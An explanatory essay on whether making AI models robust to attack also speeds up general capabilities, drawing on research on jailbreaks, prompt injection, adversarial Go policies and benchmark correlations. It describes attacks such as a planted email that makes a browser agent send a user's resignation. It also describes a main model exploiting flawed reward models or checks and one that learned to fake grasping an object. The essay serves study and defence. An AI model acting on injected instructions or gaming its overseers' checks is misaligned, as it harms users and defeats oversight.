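# Does making AI models robust to attack also speed up AI capabilities?

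## What do adversarial robustness, general capability and capabilities externality mean?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. In machine learning, a model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Spam filters were among the early targets, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first demonstrated attacks on them to 2004. Interest grew after 2013, when researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misread it. Robustness matters more now that companies sell chatbots, as well as software agents that read their users' email.

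People who work on AI safety generally want robust models, but some worry that robustness research might speed up the development of the systems that concern them. This could happen if the easiest way to make a model hard to fool is to make it more capable overall, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI suggested in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Judging this risk requires definitions, because "robust" and "capable" have more precise meanings in AI research than in everyday use.

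### Average-case and worst-case performance

Developers normally judge a model by its average-case performance, which is how well it does on ordinary inputs, when nobody is trying to trick it. For models that sort things into classes, another name for this is clean accuracy. An exact statement needs a loss function L, a rule that gives each answer a penalty. Write x for an input, y for the correct answer and h(x) for the model's answer. The average-case loss is then

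E[ L(h(x), y) ]

where E stands for the average over ordinary inputs. The lower the loss, the better the performance.

For worst-case performance one adds an attacker. Before the model receives the input, the attacker may alter it by some change δ, taken from a set Δ of allowed changes, and picks whichever change does the most damage:

E[ max over δ in Δ of L(h(x + δ), y) ]

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets the two formulas side by side in nearly this form. The worst-case formula still begins with an average, because it takes the worst thing an attacker can do to each input and then averages the damage over all inputs. The plus sign suits images, where a change means adding small numbers to the pixels. For text, x + δ means the text after the attacker's edits.

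Suppose a spam filter sorts 100 emails, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. It sorts 95 of the original emails correctly, so its average-case loss is 5/100, or 0.05. An attacker may then reword each email by swapping at most ten words, as long as a human reader would still sort it the same way. The filter fails on an email if any permitted rewording produces a wrong answer. If it fails on 60, its worst-case loss is 60/100, or 0.60, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 40%. This difference of 55 percentage points between average-case and worst-case performance is the robustness gap.

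The five emails that the filter originally got wrong stay wrong, because the attacker can leave them unchanged. Worst-case performance therefore can't be better than average-case performance as long as Δ includes "no change". An attack success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. The attacker fooled the filter on 55 of the 95 emails that the filter had originally classified correctly, which is 58%, but the filter fails on 60 of all 100 attacked emails.

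The figure of 40 also depends on the limit of ten words and on whether the attacker found the most damaging rewording. Ten swaps in a long email allow far more versions than anyone could try, so testers run the best search they have and report the result. A better search can only lower the 40. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, which used the network's internals, and more than 64% against weaker attacks that did not.

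Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gave another example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence published at a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy rose under its developers' own attack. When Carlini changed one character of the code, accuracy under attack was 5%. The defence was the same in both tests, but the developers had attacked it badly.

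### Three kinds of attack, and the usual remedy

An image perturbation is a change to a picture's pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a model mislabel the picture. In Carlini's example, a model correctly identifies a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels what looks like the same photograph as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini admits that nobody would gain from causing this mistake, but researchers have studied image perturbations heavily because the limits on the attacker are easy to write down.

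A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Carlini regards this as the same as the cat problem, because the model behaves well when someone asks plainly, but developers want it to behave well however someone asks.

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a test in which a user asked the company's browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Usage varies. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "direct" only for attacks that come from the user.

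The worst-case formula is much harder to fill in for language models. There is no agreed Δ for everything a person might type, and the loss is also hard to define. Carlini asks what mathematical function would equal 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and has no answer. Testers instead measure how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of attempts, which limits the attacker as the ten-word limit did in the spam filter example. According to the November update of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attackers with ten tries could still carry out a prompt injection about half the time. The figure is based on developers' reports for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the rates had been falling slightly.

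Carlini argues that adversarial robustness matters even to safety researchers who worry mainly about accidents, because attacking a model is a good way to estimate its worst-case behavior. If someone who is trying to cause a failure cannot do it, the failure is unlikely to happen by chance.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, a loop of attack, correct and retrain. Developers attack the current model and collect inputs that fool it. They pair each one with the response it should have received, which might be the label "spam", a refusal or, for an agent, carrying on with the user's task. They train the model on these pairs and then attack it again, since a model that withstands last month's attacks may still fall to new ones. Mądry and colleagues express the loop as a single problem:

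min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(hθ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The inner "max" is the attack and the outer "min" is the training. For image models, both use the same calculus, with training nudging the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss and the attack nudging the input in the direction that raises it.

After a few rounds, the spam filter might correctly classify 60 attacked emails instead of 40, but 93 ordinary ones instead of 95. Vassilev and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary inputs usually drops in this way, and that generating fresh attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation. Researchers call the lost accuracy and added computation a robustness tax.

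OpenAI runs a version of the loop on its browser agent. It used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a language model to write prompt injections. The attacking model can test an injection in a simulator, receive a record of how the agent would have reacted, and revise the injection. OpenAI then retrains the agent, prioritizing the attacks that currently work.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that adversarial training is now close to universal on leading models, but that progress on worst-case robustness is slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the method standard but flawed. It cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 production AI systems, and also says that developers' efforts have significantly increased the work needed to get past safeguards. These findings are compatible,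 because attacks can take more work than they used to and still succeed.

### General capabilities and their side effects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "general capabilities" for abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning about typical problems and making sequences of decisions in typical environments. It specifies "typical" because no learning method does well on every task that mathematics can define. The term covers prediction, classification, planning, doing research, generating text or images, carrying out clear instructions, and being helpful and informative. It also covers some properties of how people build models, such as efficiency and the ability to learn from unlabelled data, because a cheaper training method can produce a stronger model on the same budget. It does not cover skill in a single application, such as climate modelling.

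An improvement in average-case performance is not necessarily an improvement in general capability. A spam filter that goes from 95 right answers to 97 has only become better at filtering spam. The two are linked in broad models, where researchers estimate general capability by averaging performance over many ordinary tasks.

General capability is also different from commercial value. OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to keep it logged out of websites when a task does not require access, partly because of prompt injection. An agent that reliably ignored injected instructions could safely work inside a user's bank account and inbox. Customers would pay more for it, even if it reasoned, planned and wrote code no better than before. The extra revenue might later fund stronger models, but that is an indirect economic effect that needs separate evidence.

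A capabilities externality is an advance in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain it with a researcher who starts from model A and wants a higher score on some safety measure. Models B and C both have the higher score, but B is no more capable than A, while C is more capable in general. C's extra capability is the externality. In one of their examples, training language models on people's ratings of answers can make the models smarter, even if it looks like teaching them human values, because people prefer answers from smarter models. Another example is truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Only accuracy plainly belongs to general capability, so a researcher who wanted fewer side effects could work on calibration and honesty.

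The externality can appear in models other than the one the researcher builds. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend checking whether a *method* can be used to raise general capabilities, for example by measuring its effect on image recognition or video game scores. A technique invented for a small spam filter would have an externality if it also helped other people train large language models.

The definition leaves open whether the side effect is good or bad, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that advances in capability can help or harm safety. People who fear advanced AI consider the side effect harmful for two reasons. A more capable model can do more damage, whether it is misused or escapes human control, and faster progress leaves less time to work out how to prevent that damage. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an AI safety textbook, gives the example of a language model whose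 improved reasoning makes it better both at avoiding harmful answers and at deceiving people. If a safety score and general capability rise together, it is therefore unclear whether anyone is safer. Researchers with this concern ask for differential safety progress, meaning more safety than the added capability would have brought by itself. Someone who expects advanced AI to do mostly good would consider the same side effect a benefit.

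### Two claims that can come apart

The worry about robustness research conflates two claims. The first is that making a model more capable in general also makes it harder to fool. The second is that research meant to improve robustness also makes models more capable in general. Only the second describes a capabilities externality, and it does not follow from the first.

Greater capability can bring robustness. For example, pretraining, in which developers first train a model on a large general body of data, makes models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it also improves several kinds of robustness. But developers have good reason to pretrain even if no robustness researcher asks them to. Someone who spends a year on adversarial training for spam filters may end up with a filter that resists attack better but does slightly worse on ordinary mail, and nobody may learn from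 it how to build a stronger model. This link between capability and robustness implies an externality only if robustness researchers will themselves pursue general capability and add something that others would not have done anyway.

Robustness work could improve capability even if capability does not bring robustness. Capability might not bring robustness if attackers improve as fast as defenders, and OpenAI observes that its automated attacker gets stronger as the underlying models do. That attacker learned to steer an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps, and a training method that teaches a model to plan that far ahead might help agents in general. This is speculative, but a possible case is enough to show that neither claim depends on the other.

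The two claims also call for different experiments. Researchers could test whether capability brings robustness by running the same attacks on models that differ in capability but have had the same robustness training, or none. They could test whether robustness work brings capability by training two copies of a model, adding a robustness method to only one, and comparing them on general tasks. A correlation between capability and robustness across commercial models doesn't establish either claim, because the richest companies could be spending more on both.

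## Why might raising general capability be the easiest way to get a robust model?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the research agenda that FAR.AI published in March 2023, suggests in one sentence near the end that raising general capability is the easiest route to robustness. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Robustness* page lists the agenda's authors as Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, and Euan McLean. Most of the agenda is about a different problem, which explains why they wanted robust models.

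### Helper models

Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on a second AI system, the helper, to train or check it. Gleave and McLean call the powerful system, which acts in the world, the main system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the helper is a reward model, which rates answers because people can't rate millions of them. It learns from people's ratings to predict how much they would like an answer, and training then pushes the main system towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

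If the reward model gives high scores to some kind of nonsense, the main model may learn to produce that nonsense and keep producing it, because training favours whatever scores well. This can happen without the main model intending to cheat. Training in effect attacks the reward model by searching for outputs that score well, so the reward model's worst-case performance is what matters. According to the agenda, reward models for language do give high scores to gibberish, and developers limit the damage by penalizing the main model for moving too far from its starting point.

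Gleave and McLean give several families of safety plans what they describe as subjective risk ratings, based on how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. They rate the risk as "high" for human feedback and for scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, because both train the main system to get better verdicts from the helper. Imitation learning, where a model copies human demonstrations, gets "low-medium" because copying gives the model little incentive to fool anyone, but it also limits the model to around human performance. Tools that only inspect a model get "low-medium" too. Gleave and McLean expect some pressure to exploit even these tools, because a company that has spent a fortune on a model will probably adjust the training and try again after a failed check,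 which gives the model several chances to pass a flawed test.

They worry less about the main system's own robustness. A well-intentioned system that outsiders can trick is not necessarily dangerous, especially if it can repair itself. Being easy to trick can even be useful, since testers might trick a deceptive model into revealing what it is hiding.

One reasonable objection to this concern about reward models is that people can keep rating the main model's newest answers. They will mark down nonsense when it appears, and the reward model will learn from that. It then only has to be right about the sort of answers the main model currently gives, not about every possible input. Poor robustness then means that more human ratings are needed, and larger models seem to need fewer ratings to learn the same thing. The agenda accepts that fresh ratings help, but the main model may find new flaws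 faster than people can correct them, or it may learn to fool the people, as one system did when it learned to look as though it was grasping an object when it wasn't. Nobody in this argument has a good estimate of how many ratings a much stronger model would need. If the objection is right, ordinary commercial progress will supply most of the robustness that reward models require, which is one version of the claim that raising capability is the easy route.

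### FAR.AI's answer on side effects

Gleave and McLean respond in four sentences to the objection "Won't improving robustness also improve capabilities?" They believe the research they propose advances safety with limited side effects on capability, but they offer no evidence for this. They concede that raising general capability may in practice be "one of the easiest ways of getting more robust models". They therefore want safety researchers to emphasize closing the gap between average-case and worst-case performance, rather than simply raising worst-case performance.

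The spam filter from earlier correctly sorted 95 ordinary emails and 40 attacked ones, a gap of 55. A generally better filter might sort 98 and 43, which raises the worst-case score by three points but leaves the gap at 55. A filter that sorts 95 and 60 cuts the gap to 35. Someone who reports only worst-case scores can present both filters as progress on robustness.

Gleave and McLean end their reply by warning that people might confuse "safety" with "adversarial robustness". They thought many people had already made a similar mistake with "alignment", the work of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, by treating it as another name for training with human feedback. They don't spell out the harm, but a company could train a bigger model, find that it resists more attacks, and announce that it had made AI safer, even if the model was more dangerous in other ways. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness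 Improve with Scale?* (2024) later described the relationship more exactly, calling robustness necessary but not sufficient for safe deployment among adversaries.

### The argument step by step

The agenda never sets out the worry as an argument. A full version would go roughly like this:

1. Many adversarial failures come from incompetence, because the model misunderstands something about the world.
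2. Models become more competent with more data, more computation and more pretraining.
3. Developers already pay for all of these for commercial reasons.
4. General capability is therefore often the cheapest way to raise worst-case performance.
5. People who earn rewards for worst-case performance will raise it in the cheapest way.
6. So rewarding worst-case performance encourages people to build more capable models.

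Gleave and McLean assert the claim about incompetence, give evidence that pretraining helps, and say that raising capability "may" be among the easiest routes to robustness. The steps about existing spending and incentives are additions to their argument. The conclusion doesn't follow without these steps, and Gleave and McLean's advice to talk about the gap makes most sense if they had something similar in mind.

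Their example of incompetence is KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human but struggles with positions that require careful counting. They find it remarkable that systems with such glaring flaws win at all. The argument works, however, only if general training supplies the missing competence. That is plausible for a model that mistakes a cat for guacamole, but less so for a jailbreak in which the model understands the request and complies because someone has persuaded it to play a role. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) suggested that such attacks might even get worse as models improve, because more capable models pick up more of the accidental patterns in their data. He expected enough adversarial training to stop attacks that add odd strings of text to a prompt, provided the model represents its input well.

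Models improve on average with more data and computation, but there are exceptions. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* gives the example of questions about common misconceptions, which larger models got wrong more often. On robustness, the agenda cites image classifiers that resisted attack better with deeper networks, more data or pretraining. In one of these studies, extra unlabelled data raised accuracy under attack more than it raised ordinary accuracy. This makes it harder to separate progress in robustness from progress in capability by looking at the gap between the two accuracies, because adding data would raise capability and also narrow the gap.

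Developers already pay for capability, so the demand for robustness speeds it up in this way only if it leads them to spend more than they had planned. For instance, a bank might be satisfied with a model's skill but refuse to buy it until it was harder to fool, and the developer might respond by training a bigger one. Which method is easiest also depends on who is choosing. A company with a huge computing budget can wait for its next model, while a university group can't afford to pretrain one and will find it cheaper to run adversarial training on a small classifier. The argument therefore fits the few companies that train the largest models much better than most of the people who publish on robustness.

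The agenda also mentions a way that demand for robustness could increase capability, even if capability brings no robustness by itself. If defending a model reduces its ordinary performance, a developer who wants a robust model of a given quality has to start with a more capable one. Gleave and McLean call this "overshooting". They present it as a hopeful route to robust systems, but it is also a reason to build stronger models sooner.

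The step about incentives has become easier to check. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. The estimate was less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000. It credits the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, which can include refusal training, filtering of inputs and outputs, and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

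These models also differ in capability, so a comparison within one model is more informative. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 podcast interview with Gleave, the host noticed that Grok and Gemini were much harder to jailbreak on biology than on chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Each model has only one level of general capability, so something else must account for most of this difference. Gleave attributed it partly to developers having started with biology, which gave them more time to refine those safeguards, and partly to harmful biology questions being easier to tell apart from harmless ones.

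A developer that wants a better score on such a test can therefore copy its competitors' defences, whose general methods are public, without making its model more capable. The incentive argument looked stronger in 2023, when Gleave and McLean knew of no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. It still has some force, because filters need some competence too. Gleave pointed out that a small filter may fail to decode disguised text that the main model decodes easily. Many developers now use detectors that monitor the main model's internal activity instead. These take little compute and can draw on all of the main model's understanding.

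### Are vulnerability and ordinary error one problem?

Most of these steps would be unnecessary if adversarial vulnerability and test error (the reverse of clean accuracy) were the same problem, as some researchers suspected. One commenter argued this in 2018 under *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, a post about whether people worried about AI should work on capabilities. The comment quoted "Adversarial Spheres", a 2017 paper with a proof about a simple artificial dataset of points on spheres in d dimensions. Any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of a sphere is vulnerable to changes whose size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. When d is large, almost every point on the sphere is therefore close to a misclassified one, even if errors are rare.

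If something similar held for all models and tasks, reducing either test error or vulnerability to attack would advance both safety and capabilities. Asking researchers to advance robustness faster than capabilities would then make no sense, because no project could advance one without the other.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the geometry for images. Take a picture that the model classifies correctly and add random noise to each of its numbers, with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. If all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, the distance d from the original picture to the nearest error is

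d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, away from the original. The model classifies 99% of these copies correctly, yet an attacker who can choose the direction of the change will find an error more than twenty times closer. Almost all of the random noise points in directions that make no difference to the classification.

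Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distances in several real image models fairly well. On this account, adversarial examples are about as close to the original pictures as one would expect from the mistakes the same models make on noisy pictures.

Another commenter in the 2018 discussion objected that the link depends on the shape of the region where the model is wrong. Suppose red polka dots on a white sheet mark the errors. Test error is the chance that a dart lands on red, and vulnerability depends on how far a dart that lands on white is from the nearest dot. That distance is generally greater with a few large dots than with many tiny ones of the same total area. Shape does matter, but a theorem that Ford and colleagues use, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, limits how much it can help. If μ, the error rate on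 noisy copies of a picture, is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This holds for any shape, and a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows. Error and vulnerability are therefore necessarily connected to some degree, at least for noisy pictures.

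The same formula also suggests that improving robustness through accuracy requires very large reductions in error. To double the distance in the example from 0.23 to 0.47, the error rate on noisy pictures would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The result concerns accuracy on noisy images, whereas researchers usually measure general capability on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show that safety and general capability are the same. Ford and colleagues point out that their findings are therefore compatible with reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Their adversarially trained model made fewer mistakes on noisy images, and a method can achieve that while making the model slightly less accurate on ordinary ones.

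Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give a more direct reason to treat adversarial errors and ordinary test errors as separate problems. They used an artificial visual task on which they could approximate training with unlimited data. The remaining test errors were mostly near the true boundary between classes, on pictures that people would also find harder. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only attacked pictures that the task could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those left over resembled ordinary test errors. Vulnerability and test error are therefore nearly the same problem for natural inputs, but a real attacker has no reason to use only those. Training on pictures with added noise had a similar effect to restricting the attacker, so a simple, specific remedy worked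 on this task.

### How far robustness might lag behind

Gleave and McLean did not expect rising capability to solve the problem in time. In the agenda, they gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. They counted the problem as solved if attackers could not in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so an AI that outsiders could cheat out of an extra 10% in a trade would still pass.

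The 20% estimate rests on the chance that robustness improves through a sudden insight or steadily alongside capability. The paper takes seriously the possibility that today's systems only imitate intelligence and that truly intelligent ones would lack these flaws. But if so, it argues, transformative AI is probably still decades away. Anyone who expects it sooner has to account for how little progress robustness research had made in the previous decade.

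The 45% refers to the scenario in which capability comes first and then leads to robustness. Gleave and McLean expected that once much of the world economy depended on vulnerable AI, defence would attract as much money as all of information security, or even a country's military. AI systems could also do some of the research. They compare this to cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades. Codebreakers defeated the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, was still unbroken when the agenda appeared. But better machine learning also helps attackers, which is their main reason for the 35%. Human-level intelligence evidently doesn't guarantee robustness either, since people evolved among manipulators and some still lose everything they own to cults.

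Even in the 45% scenario, robustness would come too late for the purpose Gleave and McLean care about most. A helper has to withstand the main system while the main system is still in training. Making the helper more capable may achieve little if the main system gains the same capability, which is one reason they were most excited about safety methods that still work when a helper has flaws.

In the 2024 talk, Gleave asked whether the first models capable of serious large-scale harm would still be "stupid enough" to fall for simple jailbreaks. He thought the answer was far from obvious. Some 10,000 papers had not solved adversarial examples, but more computation and data had solved other problems that had resisted a decade of research. After years of arguing that attackers had the advantage, he told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that he now thought defenders could have it when the task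 was to stop language models from giving detailed, extended help with harmful requests. An attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, which is much harder than making an image classifier mislabel one picture. Experts could still find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models, but it took them weeks.

Gleave attributed this change to layers of defence rather than smarter models. His reasoning also doesn't easily apply to the reward models that the agenda began with. To fool a reward model, the main system only has to find answers that score too highly, and it gets a great many attempts during training.

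## Are more capable models harder to attack?

Go programs should be among the hardest AI systems to beat if great skill is enough to make a system robust. They play far better than any human, and an attacker can only place stones or pass. Every opponent in Go is trying to win, so a program practises against hostile play throughout its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore expected KataGo, which FAR.AI's agenda used as its example of hidden incompetence, to be unusually difficult to exploit.

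### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would look for KataGo's weaknesses instead of copying KataGo's play. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

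KataGo chooses each move by searching possible continuations, and "visits" are the unit of search. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

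More search made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary won every game when KataGo did not look ahead and 82% of games when it used a million visits per move. Even at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72%. The effect of more training was less consistent. The adversary that beat the finished network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but it did badly against an even earlier, weaker version. That version had its own weaknesses, which later versions did not share.

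KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary's results got steadily worse, and it won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

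Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, looked for a lasting defence. They began with KataGo's own adversarial training, which had continued to grow. One new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, after which KataGo's position collapsed. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more, but another adversary, which used a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

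They also ran nine rounds of attack and retraining. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, still won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The last adversary from the nine rounds took more computation to train and won 42% even at 65,536 visits. They then replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program played at a professional level but lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

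These experiments show that skill far above the human level does not guarantee robustness, even with some targeted training. They are weaker evidence on whether robustness improves with capability, because nearly all the programs were already very strong. Go programs may also be a special case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that none of the copies would create. Language models learn from much more varied data.

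### Scoring capability and safety separately

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Center for AI Safety and several universities, compared many models to find out which safety tests measure something other than general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of m models on b tests of general ability in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. For language models, they used 26 chat models and twelve tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate the others.

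They then looked for the weighted combination of the twelve tests on which the models differed most. Statisticians call the list of weights the first principal component, PC₁. Multiplying a model's rescaled results by these weights and adding them up gives its capability score:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, a large open model, scored 4.85, while the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat scored −7.56.

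Next, they ran the same models on each safety test and turned the results so that a higher score always meant a safer model. An attack success rate of 30%, for example, became a resistance rate of 70%. The last step was to compare the order of the models on the safety test with their order on capability, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

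where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Take five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of them are one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%.

Ren and colleagues call this figure the capabilities correlation. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from one more capability test. They treat anything below 40% as low. They also calculated each safety test's correlation with the amount of computation used to train the models, where they could estimate it. Their results for robustness were:

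| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen because they fooled older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and other edits | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger edits | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% | – |
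| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak templates written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written and refined by another language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | Strings of text found by an optimization method | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Small pixel changes calculated to fool the model | −41.8% | – |

Someone could therefore conclude that robustness rises with capability or that it falls slightly, depending on which test they picked.

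### Why the tests disagree

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed test sets are more likely to track capability than scores under attacks that adapt to the model. ANLI's questions were chosen to fool the models of their day, so for a model released years later they are merely hard questions. The edits to AdvGLUE's questions seem to matter just as little, since the capabilities correlation was 61.7% for the unedited questions and 65.5% for the edited ones.

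Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes new pixel changes for each model it attacks, as does adversarial training on images. This test therefore can't become too easy for better classifiers in the way a fixed set of photographs can.

This explanation fits the results for images well, but not those for jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues took all three jailbreak sets from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They used transfer attacks, which are prepared in advance and reused on other models, so the attacks were not adapted to each of the 26 chat models. In that respect the attacks were as fixed as ANLI, yet their correlations were negative.

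How a test defines failure probably matters more here. Knowledge and reasoning help a model avoid the wrong answers that count as failures on ANLI. Jailbreak tests count harmful help as failure, and the same abilities make that help more useful. A weak model may pass a jailbreak test because it loses track of a complicated prompt or produces something useless. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly warn against mistaking a model's inability to follow instructions for security. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, which makes sense because an injected command is also an instruction.

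The negative correlations are weak evidence that capability makes models easier to attack. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to be about 39 points from zero to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the one for TAP is. Even that threshold is too lenient, because it assumes the models are independent, and several come from the same developer. Developers also differ in how much safety training they do. If one company trains a small model to refuse anything suspicious, and another releases a large model that refuses very little, that pushes the correlation in a negative direction even if capability has no effect on robustness.

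The PGD figure has a different limitation, because all 63 vision models behind it had gone through adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat. Stronger adversarial training would make models more robust but less accurate, and this alone could produce a negative correlation. The figure therefore describes a trade-off among defended models and doesn't show whether undefended classifiers become harder to attack as they improve.

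### Attack competitions in 2025 and 2026

The chat models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and a fixed collection of prompts tests a model much less thoroughly than a determined person would. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has since run large public competitions in which people attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, which produced the 60,000 exploits that the Singapore Consensus mentions. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 leading models, which acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs. They repeatedly got every model to break its rules. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

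The organizers compared the models' vulnerability with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Attacks tended to succeed somewhat less often against more capable models, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not proportionally harder to attack. The organizers concluded that there was little consistent connection between capability and robustness.

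*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. Participants hid instructions in emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

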